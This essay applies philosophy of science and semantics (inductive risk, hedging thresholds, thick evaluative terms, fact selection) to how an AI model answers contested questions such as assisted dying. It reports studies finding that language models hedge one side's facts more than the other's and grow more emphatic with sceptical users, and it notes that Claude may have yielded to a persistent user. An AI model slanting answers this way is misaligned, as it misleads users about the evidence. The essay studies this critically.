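The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the argument its best-known form in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He thought the usual reasons for saying that science involves values were weak. For example, scientists choose their topics partly on the basis of values, but a critic can reply that this choice comes before the research begins.

Rudner's own argument is about the step in research where scientists accept or reject a hypothesis. No evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

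Researchers make the same choice when they set a statistical significance level. A researcher who uses the common 5 per cent level accepts that about one in twenty trials of a drug with no effect will still suggest that it has one. Rudner quotes a statistician as saying that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

*Inductive risk* is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, together with the consequences of each error. It is a problem for Schurz's reply to Putnam, which depends on keeping moral values out of the justification of scientific findings. The harm a toxic drug does to patients is a moral matter, and on Rudner's account it affects which findings scientists accept.

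Heather Douglas, another American philosopher, revived and extended the argument around 2000. In her main example, scientists study whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. They must choose a significance level, interpret ambiguous data, and decide whether to assume that very small doses are harmless. Each choice makes either false alarms or missed dangers more likely. If she is right, scientists have already traded one kind of error against the other by the time an assistant reads a study's conclusion.

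In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007), Douglas describes how earlier philosophers tried to justify theories by reason and evidence alone. She rejects that ideal and allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist demands, which she calls an *indirect* role, but not to replace evidence. For example, a scientist can demand strong proof that a chemical is safe because people could die if it isn't, but can't conclude that it is dangerous just because they dislike the manufacturer.

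### The threshold

We can derive a simple formula, which Rudner did not give, by treating the choice as a decision under uncertainty. In it, *p* is the probability that a claim is true, *F* is the harm from asserting it if it is false, and *M* is the harm from omitting it if it is true. We assume for now that the assistant can only assert the claim or omit it, and that the right choice does no harm.

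An assistant that asserts the claim goes wrong only if the claim is false, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. An assistant that omits the claim goes wrong only if it is true, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Asserting is better when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*.

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), and so

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a claim has a 0.8 probability of being true. If a false assertion is nine times as bad as an omitted truth, the threshold for asserting the claim is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so the assistant should withhold it. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the assistant should assert the claim on the same evidence.

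Nobody can measure exactly how bad it is to state a falsehood or to leave out a truth, but the formula needs only the ratio between the two, since doubling both doesn't change the threshold. A writer who thinks stating one falsehood is as bad as leaving out nine similar truths has chosen a threshold of 0.9.

### Two careful writers

A writer applying this to the claim about disabled people has to say what the claim means. One version is that some disabled people who ask for an assisted death would not have asked if they had not felt pressure from relatives, doctors or a lack of support. Battin and colleagues' finding about Oregon and the Netherlands is only indirect evidence on this, because a death rate doesn't show why anyone asked. Some people might ask under pressure even if the overall rate were no higher.

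Two hypothetical writers, Ruth and Tom, read the same studies and testimony, and both conclude that the claim is 80% likely to be true. (The number is invented, and real evidence on this question would not justify such precision.) Ruth worries that if the claim is false, stating it might lead voters to reject a law that would spare dying people great suffering, and might make disabled patients fear doctors who mean to help them. She thinks that error would be nine times as bad as leaving out a true claim, so she omits the claim. Tom states it as fact because he thinks the two errors would be equally bad: if the pressure is real and goes unmentioned, legislators would see no need to protect the people who face it.

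Both writers have kept their values to the indirect role that Douglas allows, and neither has misread the evidence or included a value judgment in the answer. Yet only Tom's readers learn of a serious objection to legalisation. Ruth's estimate of the consequences will tend to appeal to people who already favour legalisation, so writers on each side can honestly end up with different "facts".

The problem gets worse when a writer judges each claim separately. Suppose Ruth next considers the claim that safeguards stop relatives from coercing patients. She may think that omitting it would deprive people of a good law, and so accept it at a probability of 0.6. Rudner's argument allows thresholds to differ between claims, but if Ruth requires 0.9 for one side's claim and 0.6 for the other's, the side held to 0.9 would not see her answer as neutral.

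### Leaving acceptance to the reader

An obvious way to avoid choosing a threshold is to report the uncertainty and let readers apply their own. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them.

Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher, imagined a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might use to inoculate a child and a vet might use to inoculate a pet monkey. The probability that the batch is free of active virus may be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. If a scientist simply accepts or rejects the claim that the batch is virus-free, the verdict will then be wrong for one of them. Choosing the strictest standard doesn't help, because it will be too strict for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and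 the vet can each make their own decision.

This fits an AI assistant well, since its readers include people like Ruth and people like Tom. Jeffrey also mentioned that the scientist could make a separate decision for each use. Unlike a textbook, an assistant can sometimes do this, because a user may say whether she is writing a school essay or drafting a bill. But two users would then get different facts about the same law, which is in tension with OpenAI's requirement that factual content should not vary with a user's phrasing. The assistant might also apply a different standard of proof for a user who merely sounded hostile to the law.

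Rudner had anticipated the appeal to probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis is 80% likely has accepted another hypothesis, that its probability is 80%, and that accepting this one also requires deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

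In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, then repairs it, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. This distinction seems to be the right one to focus on, because an adviser chooses what to tell a minister even if she doesn't choose how confident she feels.

Rudner's reply is correct, but the problem it raises is less serious than it first appears. Suppose an assistant reports a probability of 0.8 when the evidence supports 0.7. The error misleads only readers whose threshold for acting on the claim lies between 0.7 and 0.8, whereas a flat assertion would mislead many more. However, for a claim about social pressure, an honest estimate could be off by far more than 0.1.

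The German philosopher Gregor Betz proposed in 2013 that scientists could avoid the problem without using exact probabilities. They could give a range, say that something is possible, or make a conclusion conditional on an assumption. Betz thought that with enough care they could make their claims as certain as "coal burns", leaving no practical risk of error to weigh. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses a fixed vocabulary for degrees of confidence.

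Critics reply that hardly any useful claim can be made that certain. "Some disabled people somewhere may have felt some pressure" is almost beyond doubt, but it does little to help a voter decide. Betz's conditional hedges are more useful. An assistant could write, "If pressure on disabled people would show up as a higher rate of assisted deaths, the Oregon and Dutch figures count against it." Ruth and Tom could both accept that sentence and then argue about whether pressure would show up that way.

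### Hedging in a short answer

Hedging turns the choice into one among three options, and we can add it to the calculation. Suppose a hedged sentence does a quarter of the harm of a false assertion if the claim is false, and a quarter of the harm of an omission if it is true. With a probability of 0.8, the expected costs are:

| Option | *F* = 9, *M* = 1 | *F* = 1, *M* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | 1.80 | 0.20 |
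| Hedge | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Leave out | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Ruth should now hedge instead of leaving the claim out. Tom should still assert it, but hedging would be only slightly worse for him. So hedging brings the two writers closer together even though their values haven't changed.

However, the result depends on the assumed quarter. A hedge does nearly as much harm as a false assertion if readers skim past "may" and remember only the claim, and nearly as much as an omission if they take "may" to mean "probably not". A short answer has room for only a few proper hedges, since each needs a clause about what the evidence covers. If the assistant qualifies every sentence, readers can't tell the doubtful claims from the secure ones.

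Writers must therefore state some claims without hedging. Jeffrey conceded that physics books list Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, without saying how well confirmed they are. An assistant that writes "Oregon's law took effect in 1997" has accepted that claim, and it needs some threshold for deciding which other claims to state as fact. Hedging reduces the influence of the writer's values on an answer without removing it.

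### Whether language models hedge evenly

Several recent studies suggest that language models do not apply one standard consistently. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a model can favour a side without taking a position. One is a "differential hedge rate", where the model heavily qualifies inconvenient facts but states convenient ones flatly. Another is "asymmetric skepticism", where it accepts one side's claims at face value but examines the other's closely.

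Researchers compared responses to matched requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Another model then judged how evenly each pair of responses treated the two sides. Seven leading models scored between 25% and 47%, where 100% would mean that the judge found no slant in any pair. These scores combine hedging with many other habits, such as loaded wording. Many of the requests also asked for a one-sided case ("Argue that…"), and the evidence may be stronger for one side of a pair than the other. The results are a reason to suspect that models hedge factual claims unevenly, but they don't measure uneven hedging directly.

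Phan and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its app. The instructions raised the evenness score from 39% to 51% but lowered a separate helpfulness score from 64% to 52%. Models can look more even by qualifying everything, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know what the evidence supports.

In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave three models passages about the positions of German and Dutch parties and asked what each party thought. In some trials they removed the relevant passage, made it vague or added one that contradicted it. The models did well with clear evidence. When the evidence in the German test was vague, they passed the check for admitting the evidence's limits only 61% of the time. When the German passages conflicted, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash often just adopted the position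 in the first one, though this did not recur in the Dutch test.

The models also treated some parties worse than others when the evidence was poor. The gaps depended more on the particular party than on whether it was left or right, and Peters and colleagues suspect that the models fall back on existing assumptions about a party. Other language models did all the scoring, with no human check, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The finding still matters for facts-only answers because they rely heavily on statements like "supporters say" and "opponents say", and an assistant can be overconfident about those too.

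A model's confidence can also depend on who is asking. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how three models discussed climate science with users who expressed doubt about it. With these users, a Llama model used nearly three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus, a Qwen model used moderately more, and a Mistral model hardly changed. Correcting a doubter more firmly may be justified, since omitting the truth may do more harm when the user believes the opposite. But the evidence about the climate is the same for every user, and a model that grows more emphatic with sceptics may seem to them like an opponent.

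To rule out a double standard, a developer would need to test a model on factual claims with equally strong evidence, half of them welcomed by one side and half by the other, and compare how much it hedges each half. None of these three studies includes that test.

### Choosing a standard

An assistant can state its confidence in a claim as a number if the claim rests on good data, as a forecast from a tested model does. For most claims about assisted dying, a number would suggest a precision that nobody has. Describing the evidence is better, as in "Two studies found this, both in Oregon," because the reader can then judge how much to trust the claim.

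The assistant can also name the body that holds the view, as in "The country's medical association says…". The assistant then avoids asserting the claim itself, and the reader can check what the association said. But the assistant still has to choose which body to cite, and a medical association and a disability-rights group may disagree. Attribution also makes well-established claims sound less certain than they are. "According to NASA, the Earth is round" would make a reader wonder who disagrees.

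A developer can best avoid a double standard by fixing one standard of evidence before looking at which side a claim helps. The assistant might state a claim as fact only if several independent studies support it and no comparable study contradicts it, describe the disagreement if studies conflict, and attribute the claim if only testimony supports it. Such a rule still reflects a judgment about how bad different errors would be, as Rudner would point out, and Jeffrey would add that one standard can't suit every reader. But it prevents Ruth from applying 0.9 to her opponents' claims and 0.6 to her allies'. The developer can also publish the rule, which fits Rudner's view that objectivity requires being precise about the value judgments one makes.

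A uniform standard can still burden one side more. Deaths are easy to count and pressure is hard to measure, so a strict rule will tend to exclude the claim about disabled people whether or not it is true. The assistant can reduce this unfairness by distinguishing "researchers looked and found no effect" from "nobody has measured this well". For the running example, it might write:

People disagree about whether legal assisted dying puts pressure on disabled people. Battin and colleagues found no evidence that disabled people in Oregon and the Netherlands were more likely to have an assisted death, but rates of assisted death can't show whether anyone felt pressured to ask for one.

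People can usually detect an uneven standard only by comparing claims. *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes a five-point scale for hedging, from a direct argument with no caveats to one so qualified that readers can hardly find a position. An evaluator could use it to score how heavily an AI hedges claims that help each side. The evaluator should first match the claims for strength of evidence, because weaker evidence deserves more hedging and would lead to different scores even under a consistent standard.

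A quicker check is to imagine the opposite result. Suppose Battin and colleagues had used the same data and methods but found that disabled people were *more* likely to have an assisted death. If the writer would then have added that the study was old, covered only two places and had been criticized, those cautions belong in the answer.

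## Choosing words that describe without evaluating

An assistant can state a well-established fact in wording that favors one side. "She took a lethal drug that her doctor had prescribed" and "Her doctor helped her die with dignity" could describe the same death, but only the second expresses approval. OpenAI's rule against "subjective terms" on controversial topics requires the assistant to notice such wording and replace it. The amount of information lost in the replacement depends on how a single word can both describe and evaluate.

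### Thick terms

Thick terms both describe and evaluate, while thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate with little description. Calling someone "selfish", for example, criticises her and describes her as putting herself ahead of others. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), with examples such as "coward", "brutality" and "gratitude". The facts determine when such a word applies, and when it does, someone often has a reason to act. Some thick terms make sense only within a particular moral outlook. "Chaste" belongs to a certain sexual morality, and people who reject that morality tend to avoid the word.

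In 1958 the British philosopher Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to argue against Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Suppose a guest's remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Foot thought that anyone who accepts this description would contradict herself if she denied that the remark was rude. But calling a remark rude criticizes it, so if Foot is right, a plain description of the remark entails a criticism of it, purely because of what "rude" means.

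The usual reply to Foot applies the same reasoning to a word whose values many people reject. Pekka Väyrynen, who has written a book on thick terms, sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. If every overt sexual display is lewd by definition, and everything lewd is bad in some way by definition, then anyone who admits that a carnival includes such displays must agree that something about it is bad. But many people admit that a carnival includes them and deny that this makes it bad in any way, without contradicting themselves. Foot's defenders can answer that a display can be lewd even if someone refuses to call it lewd, just as a dried plum is a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. That may justify the step from "overt sexual display" to "lewd", but a person who accepts that step can still deny that lewd things are bad.

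An assistant can avoid this dispute by giving only the description. It can report that the remark offended people because they thought it disrespectful, and let the reader decide whether it was rude. Arguments about assisted dying often contain a step like Foot's, as in "She chose the time of her death and felt no pain, so she died with dignity." Both sides could check the first half, which is a description.

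### Whether the description can stand alone

A writer can stop at the description only if she can separate it from the evaluation. R. M. Hare thought this was possible in principle. English may have no neutral word for what "lewd" describes, but a speaker can signal a neutral use with tone of voice or quotation marks.

Simon Blackburn thinks a word's description can be separated from its evaluation, partly because moral criticism seems to require it. In his example, people call grown women "cute" for looking childlike and unthreatening, and admire or envy them for it. A critic of this attitude has to identify the look and then deny that it deserves admiration. Blackburn adds that the evaluation can reverse while the description stays the same. "Frugal" is usually praise, but not for someone whose job is to entertain guests. On this view, an assistant can replace "frugal" with "spends little"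 and remove only the praise.

John McDowell doubted that words like "cruel" have neutral equivalents. He imagined an outsider who can't understand a community's moral outlook. If "cruel" were a neutral description with disapproval attached, the outsider could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases without understanding why anyone disapproves. McDowell thought this impossible. Causing pain isn't enough to make an act cruel, since dentists cause pain, and mocking a widow's grief is cruel though it causes no physical injury. To see what cruel acts have in common, the outsider would have to see what is bad about them.

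If so, a developer can't give an assistant a fixed list of neutral substitutes, because no neutral phrase covers exactly the cases that "cruel" covers. But a facts-only answer usually has to describe only one case or one law, and it can say "the guards kept him awake for four days" without a general account of cruelty. The problem remains when the assistant has to summarise many cases at once.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) accept that the outsider would fail but explain the failure differently. They argue that to call a distribution "just" is to say that it is good because of certain features of how it divides things up. The word's meaning doesn't specify which features. An outsider who doesn't know what the speakers value therefore can't predict what they will call just, even though the word has separate descriptive and evaluative parts.

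Some virtue words contain a further evaluation. On one account, an act is courageous if someone accepts harm, or a risk of harm, for the sake of goods that outweigh it, and the act is good for that reason. So a reader must judge which goals are good before she can tell what sort of act the word describes.

Their analysis suggests replacing a thick term with the details it leaves open and omitting its evaluation. Instead of calling a whistleblower courageous, an assistant can say that she published the documents to expose a fraud and knew that she could lose her job. The reader learns the goal and the risk and can judge whether the goal justified the risk.

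Väyrynen holds that the evaluation isn't part of a thick term's meaning. Listeners know that people rarely use "chaste" or "cruel" neutrally, so they treat the evaluation as background to whatever the speaker says. His evidence is that someone who rejects the morality behind "chaste" will hesitate to say "Isolde is chaste", "Isolde isn't chaste" or "Is Isolde chaste?" If praise were simply part of what the first sentence states, the denial and the question shouldn't convey it. A speaker can also set the evaluation aside indirectly, for instance by saying "Isolde is chaste, whether or not that is a good thing."

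Brent Kyle replies that the meaning of "chaste" can explain the same reluctance. Someone who thinks sexual restraint is never good in itself will conclude that nobody is chaste, so she won't treat Isolde's chastity as an open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute as unsettled, and competent speakers disagree about some of the sentences used as evidence.

If Väyrynen is right, an assistant can't make a loaded statement neutral by turning it into a question. An assistant that asks "Is it cruel to refuse a dying patient's request?" calls nobody cruel, but it invites the reader to think about the refusal in terms of cruelty. Lists of loaded words would also need revision as usage changes, since a word like "discriminate" once often meant only "tell apart".

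Everyone in this dispute agrees that thick terms normally convey an evaluation, so an assistant has reason to avoid them on contested questions. They disagree about whether a speaker can use such a term while rejecting the evaluation, and researchers have tested one way of doing that.

### Taking the evaluation back

In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) showed 779 English speakers sentences such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." Participants rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). For comparison, other participants judged speakers who took back something that follows from a word's meaning or that the words only suggest.

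| What the speaker took back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The criticism in a negative thick term, such as "rude" | 7.2 to 7.3 |
| The praise in a positive thick term, such as "friendly" | 6.0 to 6.2 |
| Part of a word's meaning, such as that a couch is furniture | 7.3 |
| A mere suggestion, such as that someone who ate "some" cookies left others | 2.7 to 3.0 |

Participants found it about as contradictory to call something "rude" and then withdraw the criticism as to deny that a couch is furniture. The contradiction ratings varied a good deal between words, with "cruel" scoring 8.05 and "honest" 5.12 when applied to someone's behaviour.

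Willemsen and Reuter think the results favour the view that evaluation is part of a thick term's meaning, although they admit that some rival theories also predict high ratings. Väyrynen objects that they tested only blunt withdrawals, whereas his view relies on indirect ones.

*Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with a stronger disclaimer, in which the speaker denied saying anything positive or negative and added, "I mean this in a fully neutral way." For negative thick terms, the 700 participants' average ratings were still clearly above the scale's midpoint of 5. Positive thick terms averaged 4.90, but few people answered near the middle, and the most common ratings were 1 and 9. Participants were therefore split over whether anyone can call an act "honest" or "generous"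 without praising it.

Willemsen and colleagues attribute the difference to what people expect of each other. Most of us expect basic honesty, so "what he did was honest" may just mean that he did what anyone should. We don't expect any cruelty, so calling an act cruel can't just mean that it met expectations. In a further experiment, readers took a positive word as weaker praise when the person had done no more than others expected.

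These sentences were short and described invented people rather than a disputed law, but they still provide little support for relying on disclaimers in an assistant's answers. "Some call the ban cruel, and I use the word neutrally" will not work for most readers, and a similar disclaimer about "compassionate" will work for only some.

The results also suggest one way bias can enter unnoticed. In debates about assisted dying, supporters tend to use warm words such as "compassion" and "dignity", while opponents use harsh ones such as "killing". A writer who thinks positive words can be neutral might delete the opponents' words and keep the supporters'.

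### Moral judgment in the word "intentionally"

Some words that look purely descriptive also depend on moral judgment. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) showed this for "intentionally" with two experiments in a Manhattan park.

In the first experiment, 78 people read about a company chairman who approves a new programme. Half read that the programme would raise profits and harm the environment, and half read that it would raise profits and help the environment. In both versions, the chairman knows this but says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit, and the programme has the predicted effects. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the help, 77% said that he did *not* help it intentionally.

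The second experiment, with 42 people, moved the story to a battlefield. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill orders a squad to the top of it. When the order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 70% said he did not do so intentionally. Across both experiments, participants rated blame at an average of 4.8 out of 6 in the harmful cases, but praise at only 1.4 in the helpful ones. Knobe suggests that this difference may explain why people applied "intentionally" differently in the two kinds of case.

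Researchers have repeated the finding many times, and *The Knobe Effect* reviews replications with other stories, cultures and age groups, but they disagree about what it means. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suspect that people call the harm intentional because denying it would sound like an excuse. Knobe takes the results as evidence that moral considerations help shape how people use the word. An assistant has the same problem under either explanation, because readers may hear "intentionally" as blame and may disagree about when it applies.

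Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a heavy sedative to relieve her distress, and expects that it may shorten her life. Knobe didn't test this case, but his results suggest that people who think her earlier death is bad will be more likely to say he hastened it intentionally than people who see it as a release. The assistant can inform both groups by leaving out "intentionally" and reporting what the doctor aimed at and what he expected: "He gave the drug to relieve her distress and knew that it might shorten her life."

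"Normal" may need similar care. Willemsen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's idea of what is normal combines what usually happens with what they think ought to happen. If an assistant means that most hospices offer a treatment, it should say that rather than call the treatment normal.

### Four ways to handle a loaded word

Suppose a law makes patients wait fifteen days between two requests for an assisted death. People who want easier access call the wait a "barrier", and people who fear abuse call it a "safeguard". Both sides sometimes use "safeguard", but the word still implies that the wait protects someone.

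- Substitute a plainer word, such as "waiting period". This is short, but it doesn't tell the reader why anyone cares about the wait.
- Attribute the loaded word, as in "Critics call the wait a barrier." This keeps the critics' view, but an answer that quotes only critics will slant toward them.
- Give both sides' words. The reader sees what the argument is about, but may think that the two words are equally apt even when the evidence favours one.
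- Give the underlying details, as in "Patients must wait fifteen days, and some die before the wait is over." The reader learns most from this version, although the writer must have evidence for the details and must choose which to include.

As with mixed claims, the details are worth including only where the point could change the reader's mind. Attributing a loaded word to the people who use it works best when the word is part of the dispute.

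An author writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes making Claude choose among these options while they were discussing a regulation on mental-health coverage in insurance. Claude had used the phrase "hollow out" and then called a stricter version of the regulation a "value-add". The author objected that a stricter mandate adds no value for people who don't want the coverage and whose premiums it raises.

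Claude agreed and offered a replacement saying that the rule extends certain obligations to small-group insurance plans that federal law exempts. It traced the mistake to writing about health insurance, where writers call mandates "protections", a missing mandate a "gap" and repeal "erosion". It proposed that for the rest of the conversation it would say who must do what, who may no longer do what, who pays and who receives. It would attribute any approving or disapproving word to a source or delete it.

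This is one conversation, and the author published it with obvious approval. A model's account of why it chose a word is weak evidence about the real cause, and Claude may partly have been giving in to a persistent user. The correction is also slanted, because it adds that for some people the mandate is "a compelled purchase", which is how an opponent would describe it. A supporter might say that everyone shares the cost of care that anyone could need.

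Claude's proposed rule is still useful because it leads writers to describe things that people can check. A writer following it might say of Oregon's law, "A doctor may prescribe a lethal drug to an adult who is likely to die within six months, and no doctor has to take part." A supporter and an opponent of the law could both accept that sentence.

To find words that need such treatment, a writer can check whether they sound natural after "truly" or "really". "Truly courageous" sounds natural, while "truly narrow" sounds odd. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen use large collections of text to separate evaluative adjectives from descriptive ones, and their results suggest that "truly" and "really" often highlight a word's evaluative meaning. The check is rough, and it won't catch loaded nouns such as "barrier".

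### Naming assisted dying

The name of the practice is the hardest wording choice in the running example, because every common name favours someone.

The term "assisted suicide" is informative because it distinguishes the practice from euthanasia, but many supporters object that the word "suicide" groups dying people with those whom doctors try to stop from ending their lives. Oregon's law states that actions under it do not legally constitute suicide, assisted suicide, mercy killing or homicide. This determines how Oregon's courts and insurers must treat these deaths, but not what "suicide" means in ordinary speech. Opponents can fairly say that a person who knowingly takes a lethal drug has ended her own life, and that a term which hides this is not neutral.

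"Medical aid in dying", the phrase that many American supporters prefer, removes the association with suicide. But it implies that the practice belongs to medicine, which is disputed, since some doctors hold that giving a patient a lethal drug is never medical care. The phrase could also describe a hospice nurse treating a dying patient's pain, so a reader new to the subject might not realise that it refers to a lethal drug. In Canada, the similar phrase "medical assistance in dying" includes lethal injections by clinicians, whereas American laws require patients to take the drug themselves. A reader who thought the two phrases meant the same would misunderstand comparisons between the countries.

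Opponents of euthanasia can accurately call it "killing", since a doctor who injects a lethal drug kills the patient in the same sense that frost kills plants. The word isn't a clear case of a thick term, because it can be used without condemning anything. But it sounds like an accusation when applied to a doctor, much as Väyrynen's account would predict. "Ends the patient's life" keeps the fact and softens the accusation. However, opponents use "killing" to place euthanasia among other acts that doctors must not commit, and the softer phrase leaves out that argument. The assistant can include it by writing, "Opponents regard this as killing, and believe that doctors should never kill." "Killing" is less accurate for assisted suicide, since the patient takes the drug and the doctor only supplies it.

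"Dignity" is the hardest word to handle. It fits Elstein and Hurka's pattern well, since calling a death dignified means that certain features of how the person died made it good, without specifying which features. Supporters often mean control over the time of death and freedom from helplessness. Many opponents believe that every person has dignity whatever their condition, and they hear "death with dignity" as an insult to patients who die slowly in other people's care. No plain substitute will satisfy both sides, but the assistant can name the features instead, for example by writing that the patient wanted to choose when she died and didn't want others to wash and feed her.

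An AI shouldn't remove the word "dignity" everywhere, however, because replacing it would sometimes misreport the record. Oregon's statute is called the Death with Dignity Act, and the state's annual reports list loss of dignity among the concerns of patients who used it.

With these choices, the answer might begin like this:

Some places let a doctor prescribe or give a lethal drug to a patient who asks for one. Supporters often call this "medical aid in dying", and opponents often call it "assisted suicide" or "killing". In Oregon, the patient must take the drug herself.

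After that opening, the assistant can use "assisted dying" as a short label, because the reader knows what it covers. The label is still gentler than some opponents would like. The assistant could switch to each user's preferred name, but then two users could read differently loaded accounts of the same law. Keeping one label for everyone is fairer, as long as the assistant doesn't lecture users who prefer another.

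### Evaluation in OpenAI's sample answers

OpenAI's examples show how easily evaluative wording gets into an answer. In the exchange about adopting a dog or buying one from a breeder, OpenAI rejects an answer that ends by warning that some commercial breeders, such as "puppy mills", "may prioritize profit over animal welfare". "Puppy mill" is a thick term for a business that breeds many dogs in bad conditions. If the assistant has evidence, it could instead describe the conditions, such as the number of dogs and the size of the cages.

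OpenAI comments that the answer's tone might put off people who are considering breeders "for valid reasons". The word "valid" is also evaluative, and it doesn't specify the reasons. A plainer reply would say that a breeder can often show a buyer the puppy's parents and that a shelter often charges less. Calling adoption "wonderful" or the animal "a dog in need" would reintroduce evaluation, even if the reply also said something kind about breeders.

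OpenAI's approved answer on raising taxes for the wealthy has a similar problem. The assistant says in its own voice that governments can use the money to "improve the quality of life" of citizens, which is a mixed claim, but it attributes the risks for investment and growth to opponents, who "suggest" them. A reader could easily conclude that the benefits are better established than the costs. The phrase "tax burdens" favours the other side, since it describes taxes from the payer's point of view. The two slants don't cancel out, because a reader may notice only one.

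OpenAI wants some answers to use evaluative wording. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the approved answer calls the celebration "a meaningful way to honor history". OpenAI treats the question as a request for reassurance, which a list of facts would not provide.

### When the mild word misleads

Choosing the least emotional word sometimes misleads the reader. In its approved answer about Tiananmen Square, OpenAI refers to the "protests and massacre" of 1989 and mentions that people also call them the June Fourth Incident. "Massacre" is a thick term, which conveys both condemnation and the fact that many people died. "Incident" conveys no condemnation, but someone who read only that word wouldn't learn that soldiers had shot anyone. An assistant that avoids "massacre" therefore has to say in other words that soldiers killed many people.

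Euphemisms for torture work the same way. After 2001, American officials used the phrase "enhanced interrogation techniques" for methods that included waterboarding, in which interrogators strap a prisoner down, cover his face with a cloth and pour water over it so that he feels he is drowning. The phrase hides this, and "enhanced" sounds like praise. Some American newspapers avoided the word "torture" for years because the government disputed that the methods were torture. In 2014 *The New York Times* announced it would use the word where it knew interrogators had inflicted pain on a prisoner to get information.

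The newspaper had good grounds for the change. The United Nations Convention against Torture defines torture, roughly, as severe pain or suffering that officials intentionally inflict for purposes such as getting information. An assistant can compare a method with that definition, which it couldn't do if the word only expressed condemnation. People can still disagree about how to apply the definition. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department claimed that physical pain counted as "severe" only if it matched the pain of something like organ failure. The department later withdrew that reading. The definition also requires that the pain be inflicted intentionally, and Knobe's results suggest that people more readily call an act intentional when they condemn it.

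If an assistant used only words that every party accepts, any government could remove "torture" from its answers by objecting to the word. A better policy is to describe the method first, then say whether it meets the treaty's definition and who disputes that.

"Terrorist" is a harder case because states have never agreed on a general definition. They disagree, for example, about whether the word covers armed resistance to an occupation. The BBC's editorial guidelines tell journalists to use the word only when attributing it to someone, and to prefer specific descriptions such as "bomber" or "gunman". In October 2023 British ministers criticised the broadcaster for applying this rule to Hamas, which British law lists as a terrorist organisation. John Simpson, the BBC's world affairs editor, answered that calling people terrorists means taking sides.

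The rule is defensible if the specific description is complete. "Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel, most of them civilians, and took about 250 hostages" gives readers all the facts they need to condemn the attack. "Militants carried out an operation" would also comply with the rule, but it would conceal what happened. The BBC also has to apply the rule the same way everywhere, because using "terrorist" freely for attacks in London but not for attacks abroad would be taking a side.

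An assistant can check a mild phrase by asking what a reader who knew nothing else would believe. Someone who read only that a law "offers medical aid to dying patients" might think it paid for hospice care. If the law lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs, the answer has to include the word "lethal" or something equally clear, even though it may make some readers uncomfortable.

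## Choosing which facts to mention

A writer can state only well-supported claims, in plain words, and still favour one side by what she leaves out. Thousands of true statements bear on whether assisted dying should be legal, including facts about who asks for it, how the drugs work, how doctors who take part feel afterwards, what hospice care costs and how each country's law has changed. A short answer has room for about ten. Telling an assistant to keep to the relevant facts doesn't settle which ten to include, because relevance depends on a person's concerns, and users have different concerns. *Selection* is the choice of which true and relevant facts an answer includes.

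### Weber on what makes a fact matter

Max Weber addressed this problem in a 1904 essay on objectivity in the social sciences. Any stretch of history contains endlessly many events, each with endlessly many causes, so nobody can describe all of it. Researchers pick the small part that connects with something they or their society care about. Weber called this connection *value-relevance*, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Heinrich Rickert.

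People can find a fact value-relevant without approving of it. A historian may study the Reformation because religion matters to her readers, without thinking the Reformation was good. Similarly, a supporter and an opponent of assisted dying can both care that some patients ask for it to avoid burdening their families. The opponent may see this as a sign of pressure, while the supporter may see a considerate person making her own choice.

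Weber still wanted findings to be value-free, so that someone from a distant culture with no interest in the question could check them. This is a good defence of a single finding but a weaker defence of an answer that combines ten, because the overall impression depends on which ten the writer picked.

In *Science as a Vocation*, Weber warned that letting "the facts speak for themselves" is the most unfair way for a teacher to press a political position on students. A speaker at a political meeting is open about his side, so listeners can allow for it, but students get no such warning when a lecturer mentions only the facts that suit him.

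Weber believed that every party has some awkward facts to face, and his advice to point them out is a good rule for an assistant. Supporters of legalising assisted dying may not like to hear that many patients worry about being a burden, and opponents may not like Battin and colleagues' finding about disabled people in Oregon and the Netherlands. An answer that includes both facts is less likely to be mistaken for advocacy.

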